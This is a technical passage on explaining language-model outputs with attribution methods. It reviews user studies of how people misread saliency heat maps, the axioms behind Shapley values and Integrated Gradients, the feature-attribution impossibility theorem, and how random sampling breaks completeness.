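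Jacovi and Goldberg ask for "aligned faithfulness", which requires an explanation to be accurate and to mean what its readers will take it to mean. Developers can't control how readers interpret an explanation, so they should design the method around the interpretation they expect. In Jacovi and Goldberg's design, the model first makes a prediction from the full text. A selector then picks highlights, and a final step verifies that the model makes the same prediction from the highlighted words alone. Readers can correctly take these highlights as supporting evidence, but they would be wrong to think that nothing else informed the decision.

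The same approach can guide the choice of an attribution contract. For a false summary, computing a map that credits only the document is safer than printing a warning about the self-attribution fallacy under a map that doesn't, because the engineer will read either map as being about the document. The explainer can choose which question to answer to suit the reader, but should not adjust the scores for that purpose. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that social attribution can promote plausibility at the expense of faithfulness.

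### How people read coloured words

Even a reader with the right question in mind may misjudge the scores. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 50 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who were told that a model was judging whether English reviews were positive or negative. Each worker saw 150 sentences from the reviews, with every word shaded according to its score, and was asked about one word per sentence, "How important (1-7) do you think the word […] was to the model?"

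The scores were random because the experiment tested how people read a map, and even a faithful map need not make sense to them. Random scores also covered the whole range of shades evenly. No rating is correct for a given shade, so Schuff and colleagues looked for factors other than shade that changed the ratings. They fitted a statistical model to the 7,500 ratings to separate the effects of these factors from each other and from the habits of individual workers.

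They then repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers, who gave 3,750 ratings of sentences for a supposed fact-checking model. A third study used real Integrated Gradients scores for English reviews. Its 60 participants gave 9,000 ratings, a third of them on ordinary heat maps and the rest on two alternative displays. For ordinary heat maps, these factors had a statistically significant effect in addition to the shade itself:

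| Factor | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no |
| How many sentences the person had already rated | yes | yes | no |
| Rank of the word's shade within its sentence | yes | no | yes |
| Strength of the word's sentiment | yes | not tested | no |
| Word frequency | no | no | yes |
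| Word position, capitalisation, grammatical role | no | yes | no |

The shade had by far the strongest effect in the first study, so people did respond to the scores. Word length was the only other factor that mattered in all three studies. In the first study, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suspect that ratings rise because longer words get a larger patch of colour. The other results are less consistent, and some of the gaps in the last column may be due to the smaller number of ratings.

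Participants gave higher ratings to strongly positive or negative words. This looks like social attribution, as if they were partly judging how much the words would matter to them rather than how much they affected the model. One participant rated a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they couldn't see why punctuation would be important. If the model had relied on the full stop, this participant would have discounted a correct explanation.

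Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies. Bar charts, which give every word the same space, removed the effect of word length. The other remedy used the ratings from the first study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, and adjusted their shades to compensate. This flattened the drift in ratings over the session, but it replaced the word-length bias with a different one that was just as bad. The effect on drift is also somewhat uncertain, because drift was not significant on the ordinary heat maps in that study. Neither remedy removed most of the other biases.

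The scores of neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, asked the same question about 150 Wikipedia sentences and analysed responses from 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw SHAP scores, which approximate Shapley values. With random scores, a word's rating moved towards the score of the word on its left if the two formed a phrase, so a dark "New" could make a paler "York" seem more important. If the two words were unrelated, the rating moved away from that score.

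With SHAP scores, by contrast, only the right-hand neighbour within a phrase had a significant effect, and the direction of that effect depended on the rated word's own score. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that this is because the SHAP scores of nearby words depend on each other. They call the study a "proof of existence", which seems right, because it shows that neighbours can distort how people read a score, but the size and direction of the distortion on a new heat map are hard to predict. The study also reproduced the word-length bias in a third kind of text.

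### User studies of attribution for generated text

All of these participants saw maps for classifiers. Two 2025 studies asked people about attributions for text generated by a language model, but both measured preference, not understanding.

*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users group the words of a prompt, then computes Shapley values for the groups. The values explain the probability that the model's answer passes a test the user defines, such as containing "no". The researchers recruited ten people who had never worked with attributions, six of whom had machine-learning experience. After an instructional video, each participant made explanations for five kinds of task and then rated the tool from 1 to 7.

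| Statement | With experience | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to use | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Easy to learn | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| Helpful in understanding the language model | 5.8 | 6.3 |

The novices struggled more with the tool but rated it higher for helping them understand the model. With four novices, this could easily be chance. It could also mean that they overestimated their understanding, which the study did not test.

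In a second stage, four other people with machine-learning expertise compared ten sets of three explanations and picked the most helpful in each. 64% of the time they chose the explanation that CafGa users had made, compared with 28% for MExGen, the automatic method by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, and 8% for PartitionSHAP, an approximate Shapley method from a widely used library. This is decent evidence that people prefer explanations divided up by other people, but preference is a poor guide to whether people read the scores correctly.

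In Boyle and colleagues' worked example, a model advises against a restaurant whose only dish is steak tartare, for a customer who dislikes raw meat. The user regroups the words until phrases such as "only dish" get their own high scores, and concludes that the model followed the correct reasoning. Regrouping also raised the fidelity score on a deletion test from 0.77 to 0.96. But the scores show only that removing these phrases makes the answer "no" less likely, not that the model combined the facts as a person would. The user's conclusion is therefore itself a social attribution.

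Monteiro Paes and colleagues surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company. Each saw news articles with summaries by a small model, and compared pairs of heat maps over the articles. In one comparison, one map explained the log-probability of the original summary, and the other explained the BERTScore similarity between that summary and the one the model writes when parts of the article are missing. Asked which map better explained how the model generated the summary, 57% chose the BERTScore map and 35% chose the log-probability map. But the two maps explain different quantities, so neither is better in general.

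The practitioners also compared methods, and their judgements did not match the automated tests well. They rated C-LIME, which fits a linear model to the effects of removing a few passages at a time, as significantly more faithful than L-SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from nearby passages. Yet in a deletion test on the same model and dataset, C-LIME scored 13.6 and L-SHAP scored 13.8 (higher is better). PartitionSHAP scored only 9.4 on that test, but its ratings from the practitioners did not differ significantly from those of either other method. Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the user study agrees with the automated evaluation, which is hard to reconcile with these results. They acknowledge that the survey measured perceived rather than actual faithfulness.

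Neither study tests whether stating the contract reduces misreading. A simple test could show two groups the same attribution map for a false summary, but tell only one group what the method held fixed and which words could receive credit. Both groups would then judge whether the source document contributed to the error, which the experimenters would already have determined by altering the document. A third group given random scores would show how much of the participants' confidence was warranted.

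### Can an expert rely on the specification?

Attributions are arguably tools for engineers, who can read the specification. The crowdworkers had no specification to read, so their mistakes are little evidence of how someone who knows what a baseline is would interpret the scores.

The evidence on experts is not reassuring, though. The participants in Monteiro Paes and colleagues' study were all practitioners. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists developed unwarranted trust despite some understanding of the mathematics. A specification can also correct a false belief about the question without changing how a heat map looks. If long words seem important because they have larger patches of colour, knowing the baseline won't help, but a bar chart might. The studies that measured this bias used laypeople, so it is unknown whether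 experts share it.

A specification also doesn't help people who never see it, and an attribution for a harmful output may end up with a manager, a lawyer or a journalist. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues note that laypeople can gain warranted trust by proxy, through an expert's judgement. This works better if the expert passes on a conclusion in words instead of the heat map. In the case of the false chief executive where the document barely mattered, the expert could write a sentence that a layperson can understand and another expert can check: "With the document blanked out, the probability that the model writes this name falls only from 61% to 41%."

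## What do the classical axioms guarantee, and what do they leave open?

Two runs of the model are enough to show that blanking out a document lowers the probability of a name from 61% to 41%, and anyone with access to the model can repeat them. A heat map also divides that change among the document's words, and no similar experiment shows which division is right. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, report that none of the empirical tests they could think of showed whether a bad result came from the attribution method, the model, or the unusual inputs that the test itself creates. They turned instead to axioms, which are properties that any acceptable division must have. One can prove that a method satisfies an axiom without examining any heat maps.

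### Four axioms and one value

Game theorists got there first. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a group of players earns together. In attribution the players are features, and the value function $v(S)$ is the explained quantity when only the features in the set $S$ are present. It is convenient to measure it from the baseline, so that $v(\emptyset) = 0$. Write $N$ for the set of all $d$ features. The four axioms are:

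- Completeness: the scores sum to $v(N)$.
- Symmetry: two features that always add the same amount, whichever other features are present, get the same score.
- Null player: a feature that never adds anything gets zero. Machine-learning papers often call this axiom "dummy".
- Linearity: if $v = a v_1 + b v_2$, each feature's score for $v$ is $a$ times its score for $v_1$ plus $b$ times its score for $v_2$.

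Only one rule satisfies all four, and it is the Shapley value:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term in brackets is what feature $i$ adds to the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

Suppose "capital" alone raises the log-probability of "Paris" by 1, "France" alone raises it by 4, and the two together raise it by 9. If "capital" is added first, it adds 1 and "France" adds 8. If "France" is added first, it adds 4 and "capital" adds 5. The averages are 3 for "capital" and 6 for "France".

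The proof that no other rule works starts from very simple value functions called unanimity games. The game $u_T$ is worth 1 if every feature in $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. Features outside $T$ are null players, so they get 0. Features inside $T$ are interchangeable, so they get equal scores, and by completeness each gets $1/|T|$. The axioms leave no choice here. Every value function is a weighted sum of unanimity games, $v = \sum_T c_T u_T$, with only one possible set of weights, so linearity settles every other case too:

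$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{c_T}{|T|}$$

In the example, the weights are 1 for "capital", 4 for "France" and 4 for the pair, since 9 − 1 − 4 = 4. Each token gets its own weight plus half of the pair's weight, which again gives 3 for "capital" and 6 for "France". The equal split comes from the symmetry axiom and doesn't correspond to anything inside the model.

### The axioms behind Integrated Gradients

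A neural network's inputs can take any numerical value, so "present" and "absent" are only two points on a scale. Sundararajan and colleagues begin with two axioms suited to such inputs.

Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. Plain gradients can violate this axiom. For example, the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. With a baseline of $x = 0$ and an input of $x = 2$, the outputs differ, but the gradient at the input is zero, so $x$ gets a score of zero.

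Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows how Deep SHAP, which applies Shapley values layer by layer, violates this axiom. For the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$, with all three inputs at 1 and a baseline of zeros, the scores are ¼, ¼ and ½ if the network multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, but ½, ¼ and ¼ if it multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ first. The Shapley value of the whole function is ⅓ for each input. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass credit back through the layers, also violate the axiom because they replace gradients with finite differences, for which the chain rule does not hold.

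A path method such as Integrated Gradients follows a path $\gamma$ from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and gives feature $i$ the score

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial \gamma_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

On the straight line $\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$, the last factor is always $x_i - x'_i$, so the integral reduces to the Integrated Gradients formula from the translation example.

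Path methods satisfy completeness because adding up a function's rate of change along a path gives its total change. Sensitivity follows from completeness because, if the input and baseline differ in only one feature, that feature must account for the entire difference in output. Path methods also satisfy linearity, implementation invariance and the null-player axiom.

To choose among paths, Sundararajan and colleagues require that a method preserve symmetry. If swapping two features never changes the function's output, and the two have equal values in the input and in the baseline, they must get equal scores. On the straight line from baseline to input, two such features stay equal. On any other path, some pair differs for part of the way, and one can construct a symmetric function that changes only there and gives the two unequal scores. Integrated Gradients, which follows the straight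 line, is therefore the only single-path method that always preserves symmetry.

An average over several paths can satisfy the same axioms, though, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the Shapley value with a fixed baseline averages over all $d!$ paths that switch features one at a time from their baseline value to their actual value.

These proofs also need the gradient to exist along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues state completeness for functions that are differentiable almost everywhere, but Lerma and Lucas have since shown that this condition is too weak, as *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) notes. A straight path can run along a kink for its whole length. The smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, has a kink wherever $x_1 = x_2$, which includes every point between (0, 0) and (1, 1). One can program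 it as $x_1 - \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ or as $x_2 - \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. Standard software sets the slope of $\max(0, z)$ at $z = 0$ to zero, so $x_1$ gets all the credit in the first version and none in the second. Symmetry and implementation invariance both fail, but the scores still sum to 1, so checking completeness would not reveal the problem. Models that switch between sub-networks create more serious breaks.

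### What a user can count on

| Axiom | What a user can count on | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores account for the whole change from the baseline | Each share belongs to the right feature |
| Sensitivity | If only one feature differs from the baseline and the output changes, its score is not zero | A feature that matters has a nonzero score when other features differ too |
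| Null player | A feature that the model ignores gets zero | The model ignores any feature with a score of zero |
| Symmetry | Features with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal scores | Features with equal scores have interchangeable roles |
| Linearity | The scores for a sum of outputs are the sums of the separate scores | A small total means small effects throughout |
| Implementation invariance | Reprogramming the model without changing its outputs leaves the scores alone | The scores show how the model computed its output |

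The null-player axiom guarantees a zero attribution for a feature with no effect, but the converse doesn't hold, because a feature can also get a zero when its effects cancel. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials that assumed the converse. It concluded from Shapley values near zero that the corresponding rules had no effect on patients' survival.

Linearity lets an analyst add up the scores for "Le", "chien", "est" and "noir" to explain a whole sentence. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives another use. If several models vote on a prediction, the scores for the vote are the weighted sum of the individual models' scores.

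Implementation invariance requires identical scores for two models that give the same outputs for every input, even if one looks up a fact and the other works it out. This is fine for someone who asks which inputs the output depends on, but no method that satisfies the axiom can support the claim that a model "reasoned correctly".

### Same axioms, different scores

The toy product from earlier, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1), shows how much freedom is left. With a baseline of $(a, b)$, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients happen to agree:

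$$\phi_1 = \frac{(1-a)(1+b)}{2}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{(1-b)(1+a)}{2}$$

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, −3) | 0 | −1 | 2 |

Every row satisfies every axiom. The scores in each row sum to 1, which is the change in the output. Symmetry requires equal scores only for the baseline (0, 0), because only there do the two features start from the same value. $x_1$ gets zero with both (1, 0) and (0, −1), although it changes only with (0, −1). In that case, raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 lowers the product by 1 when $x_2$ is −1 and raises it by 1 when $x_2$ is 1, and the two effects cancel.

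With the baseline (0, −3), $x_1$ gets a negative score, even though raising it from its actual value would raise the output. The calculation is correct. Raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 changes the product by −3 if $x_2$ is still at −3 and by +1 if $x_2$ is already at 1, and the average is −1. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. That is true, but the meaning is always relative to the baseline.

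Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that gives an output near zero and contains no signal. All four baselines in the table meet the first condition. For text they recommend all-zero embeddings, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a word's embedding approaches zero as its importance does. They admit that the all-zero input is not a valid text.

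The two methods can also disagree. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value along the straight line from the baseline to the input and so determines the output by itself. The Shapley value gives each variable ½, because neither raises the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

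Sundararajan and Najmi find that for continuous inputs, infinitely many methods satisfy Shapley's four axioms. To single one out, they first require that changing a feature's units, say from Celsius to Fahrenheit, leave the scores alone. They then need one more axiom, and the choice of that axiom determines the winner:

- Demand monotonicity: if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it never lowers its own score. This leads to the Shapley value with a fixed baseline.
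- Proportionality: if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the scores are proportional to the features' values. This leads to Integrated Gradients.

For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (5, 1) with a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients attributes 180 to $x_1$ and 36 to $x_2$, the same 5 to 1 ratio as the inputs. The Shapley value attributes 170 and 46. Few people reading a heat map of a prompt will have an opinion on which of these two axioms they need.

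### Two ways to leave a feature out

The value function leaves the same kind of freedom. Shapley's axioms start from a given $v$, but a model doesn't come with one, since it needs a complete input. Sarpong and Commey list three common choices:

$$v_{\text{ref}}(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$$

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{X'}\big[f(x_S, X'_{\bar S})\big]$$

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

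Here $\bar S$ is the set of absent features. The single-reference version replaces them with fixed baseline values. The marginal version replaces them with random values drawn without regard to the present features, while the conditional version draws only values that fit the present features. The marginal and conditional versions agree when all features are independent, but words in a sentence never are.

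Suppose a model's output depends on "Faso" in "Burkina Faso" but not on "Burkina". If we keep "Burkina" and replace "Faso" with a random word, the input becomes something like "Burkina lamp" and the original output does not return. If we instead choose a replacement that fits the context, it is almost always "Faso", so the output returns and "Burkina" appears to have restored it by itself.

Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_2$, and let the two features always be equal, both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. The input is (1, 1).

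| Value function | $v(\emptyset)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Conditional | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | ¼ | ¼ |

The model does not use $x_1$, yet the conditional version gives it half the credit. This breaks the guarantee most users have in mind, that a feature the model does not use gets zero. It is still consistent with the null-player axiom, because the axiom concerns $v$, and $x_1$ changes the conditional $v$. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients. It used only three of the ten features, but the conditional version also gave nonzero scores to the other seven. In an audit for discrimination, such a score could wrongly suggest that a model uses a protected attribute.

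They also found that the conditional version breaks down when data are sparse. If every value in the input is unique in the data, knowing any one feature identifies the whole record. Whichever feature comes first in an ordering then gets all the credit, so averaging over the orderings gives every feature the same score. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to cause this. All but the shortest prompts are usually unique too, so nobody can compute the conditional version for text by looking up matching examples. A second model has to fill the gaps, and the scores then depend on that model too.

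Researchers disagree about which version is right. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the marginal one, on the grounds that leaving a feature out is an intervention on the model's input rather than an observation of the feature's value. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) cites the opposing argument, that marginal scores can mislead when features are highly correlated, and proposes a version that uses knowledge of which features cause which. Papers also use the word "interventional" differently. Sarpong and Commey use it for the marginal version, whereas *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses it for replacements that follow the causal structure of the data.

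Much of this dispute goes away once the question is stated. The marginal version suits questions about what the model responds to, although it requires feeding the model odd inputs such as "Burkina lamp". The conditional version suits questions about what a feature reveals about the output. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes a case where the conditional version gives a feature with a coefficient of zero as much credit as the correlated feature that the model uses. That result is sensible if the question is what the feature reveals about the output, but wrong if the question is what the model responds to.

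A complaint in *Explainable AI needs formalization* has a similar source. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both credit suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target. For example, a model might read a sensor that records a signal plus noise and subtract the reading of another that records only the same noise. The noise sensor does not predict the target by itself, but the model uses it, so crediting it is a mistake only if the question was which inputs are associated with the target.

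### The impossibility theorem

Users may be unable to answer their question from the scores even when the baseline, the value function and the method are all reported. The main theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues (PNAS, 2024) is a precise version of this claim for one large class of questions.

The user wants to know how the model's output changes when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ from its value in the actual input $x$ and the other features stay fixed. The two candidate behaviours are $g^{(0)}$ and $g^{(1)}$, such as rising and falling. The user sees only the attribution scores and decides between the candidates by applying a test, possibly randomised, to those scores.

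Bilodeau and colleagues judge a test by its worst case. Its specificity is the lowest probability of answering $g^{(0)}$ across all models that behave like $g^{(0)}$ near $x$. Its sensitivity (unrelated to the axiom of that name) is the lowest probability of answering $g^{(1)}$ across all models that behave like $g^{(1)}$ there. The theorem has four conditions:

- The attribution method is complete for every model, input and baseline, where the baseline may be a single point or a distribution.
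- The method is linear in a narrow sense. If the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score is the score it would get from its own function alone.
- The features are continuous, and the baseline puts some probability on values of feature $j$ outside the neighbourhood in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. It includes the functions that follow either candidate behaviour inside the neighbourhood and consist of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

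Under these conditions, every test satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A test that ignores the scores and answers $g^{(1)}$ with probability $\tau$ has sensitivity $\tau$ and specificity $1 - \tau$, which is exactly this limit. "No better than random guessing" therefore means that the scores cannot improve the guarantee that holds for all models in the class. A user who reads the scores will not necessarily be wrong half the time.

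The proof constructs two models that differ in the way the user cares about but have the same score. For an example with one feature, let the input be 1, the baseline 0 and the neighbourhood the values from 0.8 to 1.2. Each model is linear between the points below.

| Model | $f(0)$ | $f(0.8)$ | $f(1)$ | $f(1.2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising near the input | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Falling near the input | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |

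With only one feature, completeness fixes the score at $f(1) - f(0)$, which is 0 for both models. Every complete method gives this score, so no test based on it can tell the models apart. If a test answers "falling" with probability $h$ when the score is 0, its sensitivity is at most $h$ and its specificity is at most $1 - h$.

For several features, Bilodeau and colleagues build the model as a sum of one-feature functions, and linearity reduces the problem to the case above. Whatever the model does inside the neighbourhood, they can give the feature any score by changing only the slope outside it.

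Bilodeau and colleagues accept that a single number can't determine a whole function. They argue that models with identical scores can be opposites in the respect the user is asking about, and that such models are simple.

The theorem is about what users can learn from methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the marginal version of SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients for sufficiently smooth models. Later papers often describe the theorem instead as a conflict between axioms. Sarpong and Commey write that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable desiderata at once, and *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) incorrectly states that completeness and linearity cannot coexist.

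Caraker and colleagues prove a different conflict between desiderata. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking can reflect each individual model, stay the same after retraining and put every pair of features in order. They call a ranking with the last property "complete", but this doesn't mean that scores add up.

### Recourse and spurious features

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two practical tasks. In algorithmic recourse, someone wants to know whether raising or lowering a feature would improve their outcome, such as whether a higher credit score would help their loan application. In spurious-feature detection, someone checks whether the output responds at all to a feature the model should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The theorem covers both tasks because each requires telling two local behaviours apart.

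A worst case may be rare, so they also calculate an average. They take models of the form $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and explain the output at $x = 1$. They conclude that the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the slope at least a quarter of the time if $x^n$ averages between ½ and 1 over the baseline distribution. Their proof also assumes that the baseline averages zero, which the statement omits, and the result can fail without this assumption. With $n = 2$ and a fixed baseline of 0.9, the signs disagree only about 1% of the time, because the score is nearly proportional to the slope when the baseline is so close to the input.

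They then tested real networks on five standard tabular datasets, such as credit approvals and wine origins, and three sets of small images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and explained each network's output on 20 examples. To find the correct answer, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output. For recourse, they used the score itself, assuming that a high score means raising the feature helps, and for spurious features, they used the size of the score.

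SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. On tabular data, plain gradients and two other local methods, SmoothGrad and LIME, sometimes did much better. On images, every method was near chance, so those results give no reason to prefer gradients. They may mostly reflect how hard it is to predict the effect of changing a single pixel.

The experiments partly answer the objection that trained networks are better behaved than the networks used in the proof. The objection remains open for language models, which Bilodeau and colleagues did not test.

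### Leaving the axioms behind

*Prospector Heads* (2024) describes an attribution method designed to be neither complete nor linear, and cites the theorem as a motive. The method falls outside the theorem's conditions, but this doesn't guarantee that it works well, because the theorem doesn't establish how well other methods work.

Bilodeau and colleagues claim that in a small enough neighbourhood, the plain gradient detects without error whether the output responds to a feature. But how small the neighbourhood must be depends on the model. The functions $f(x) = 0$ and $f(x) = cx^2$ both have a gradient of zero at $x = 0$, yet within a distance $\delta$ the second reaches $c\delta^2$, which grows without limit as $c$ increases. A single neighbourhood works for every model only if there is a limit on how sharply the models can curve. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a similar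 conclusion in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down which functions the model could be computing. They prove that gradients are not informative when any differentiable function is possible, and that SHAP is not informative even for decision trees.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes scoring groups of features instead. It contrasts its own impossibility result, which concerns very simple functions, with that of Bilodeau and colleagues, which it describes as concerning highly non-linear functions. That description seems inconsistent with the proof, which uses rising and falling models made of a few straight lines.

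### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the task first and then running the model on the inputs that the task is about. For recourse, one raises the feature, lowers it, and compares the outputs. For spurious features, they calculate how many runs one needs. Suppose the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, and the user wants to know whether it stays at zero or reaches at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere within a distance $\delta$. Trying $n$ random values never raises a false alarm, and according to their formula it detects a real response with probability

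$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five runs detect the response 92% of the time. The factor of 2 in the formula applies when the response rises and falls again inside the interval. If it peaks at the end, it covers half as much of the interval, and five runs detect it about 67% of the time. For ten features that may all vary together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% requires around 20,000 runs, and this number grows exponentially with the number of features. Direct querying therefore works well for narrow questions but is infeasible for searching every combination of words in a long document.

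The expert's two runs are a direct query of this kind. If the document as a whole is the only eligible feature, completeness forces its score to equal the measured change in log-probability, so an attribution method adds no information. The axioms matter only when someone wants to divide that change among the words. Even then, a query may be a better way to measure the effect of a single word. In the product example with a baseline of zeros, setting either factor to zero removes the whole output, but each factor's score is only ½.

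The theorem assumes continuous inputs, but text is made of discrete tokens. Embeddings are continuous, so the theorem can apply to Integrated Gradients on a prompt, but it then concerns the model's response to a slightly altered embedding, which corresponds to no word. A Shapley value that switches tokens on and off uses only two values per token, the actual word and its replacement, so there are no nearby values at which to test the model. Bilodeau and colleagues expect their proof to extend to discrete inputs with more than a few values, and a vocabulary has many thousands. The score of "black" against a mask token shows how those two inputs compare on average, but not what the model would do with "white".

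To find that out, we can run the model once more with "white" in the prompt and "Le chien est" unchanged, and measure the new probability of "noir". One run is enough because the French words are fixed. If the model instead writes a new translation by sampling words at random, one run shows only one of the translations it might have written.

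## Which axioms still hold when a language model samples its text or switches between sub-networks?

Shapley's axioms assume that each set of features has a single value. A model that samples its words breaks this assumption because the same prompt can produce different answers, and so different values. Integrated Gradients requires the output to change continuously between the baseline and the input, and models that switch between sub-networks don't meet this requirement.

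Sampling matters only when the contract requires a new answer to each altered prompt, because computing the log-probability of a fixed text involves no random choice. Analysts often have to generate new answers when they use commercial models that return text but no probabilities.

### Fresh answers break completeness

To sample text, the model draws each token at random according to the tokens' probabilities. The software computes these probabilities by dividing every logit by a setting called the temperature and then applying the softmax, so a lower temperature makes the draws less random. If only two tokens are possible and one has a logit 1 higher than the other, the model picks that token 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 99.3% of the time at 0.2. At a temperature of 0, it always picks the most probable token.

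llmSHAP, a method and software library that Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik described in November 2025, applies Shapley values to models used this way. It removes features from the prompt, has the model answer what is left, and measures how similar the answer is to the answer for the full prompt. A second model turns both answers into lists of numbers, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. One example in llmSHAP's *Tutorials* explains the answer to "In what city is the Eiffel Tower?" It keeps "In", "is" and "the" in every prompt to save time, which leaves four features and 16 combinations.

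With only two features, $a$ and $b$, the Shapley values are

$$\phi_a = \tfrac12\big[v(\{a\}) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{a,b\}) - v(\{b\})\big]$$

$$\phi_b = \tfrac12\big[v(\{b\}) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{a,b\}) - v(\{a\})\big]$$

The value of $\{a\}$ enters the first formula with a weight of ½ and the second with a weight of −½, so it cancels when we add the scores. But if the software requests a new answer every time a formula needs a value, $\{a\}$ might return 0.6 in the first formula and 0.4 in the second. The two terms then add up to 0.1 instead of cancelling.

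The alternative is to cache one answer for each combination of features and reuse it in every formula. The table compares the two approaches, using values of 0 for the empty set, 0.3 for $\{b\}$ and 1 for both features together.

| Value used for $\{a\}$ | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draws: 0.6, then 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Cached draw of 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
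| Cached draw of 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Average of 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Both cached versions satisfy completeness but give different scores. Someone who runs the cached version once sees only one of these two rows and can't tell that the other was possible. The fresh draws leave a residual of 0.10, which at least indicates noise. Naudot and colleagues acknowledge that caching can make a model look less random than it is in use.

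llmSHAP's *API Reference* lists caching as off by default, but the tutorials turn it on. Two people who use the library to explain the same prompt may therefore get scores with different guarantees, so the caching setting is worth reporting with the scores.

### The axioms return on average

*Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) gives a formal treatment of games with random values. Let $U$ stand for everything random, so that $V(S, U)$ is an ordinary value function once $U$ is fixed. Because Shapley values are linear,

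$$\phi_i\big(\mathbb{E}_U[V(\cdot, U)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_U\big[\phi_i(V(\cdot, U))\big]$$

The Shapley values of the average game equal the average of the Shapley values over all draws. The average game gives each combination a single value, so its Shapley values satisfy all four axioms. The last row of the table shows these average scores when 0.6 and 0.4 are equally likely.

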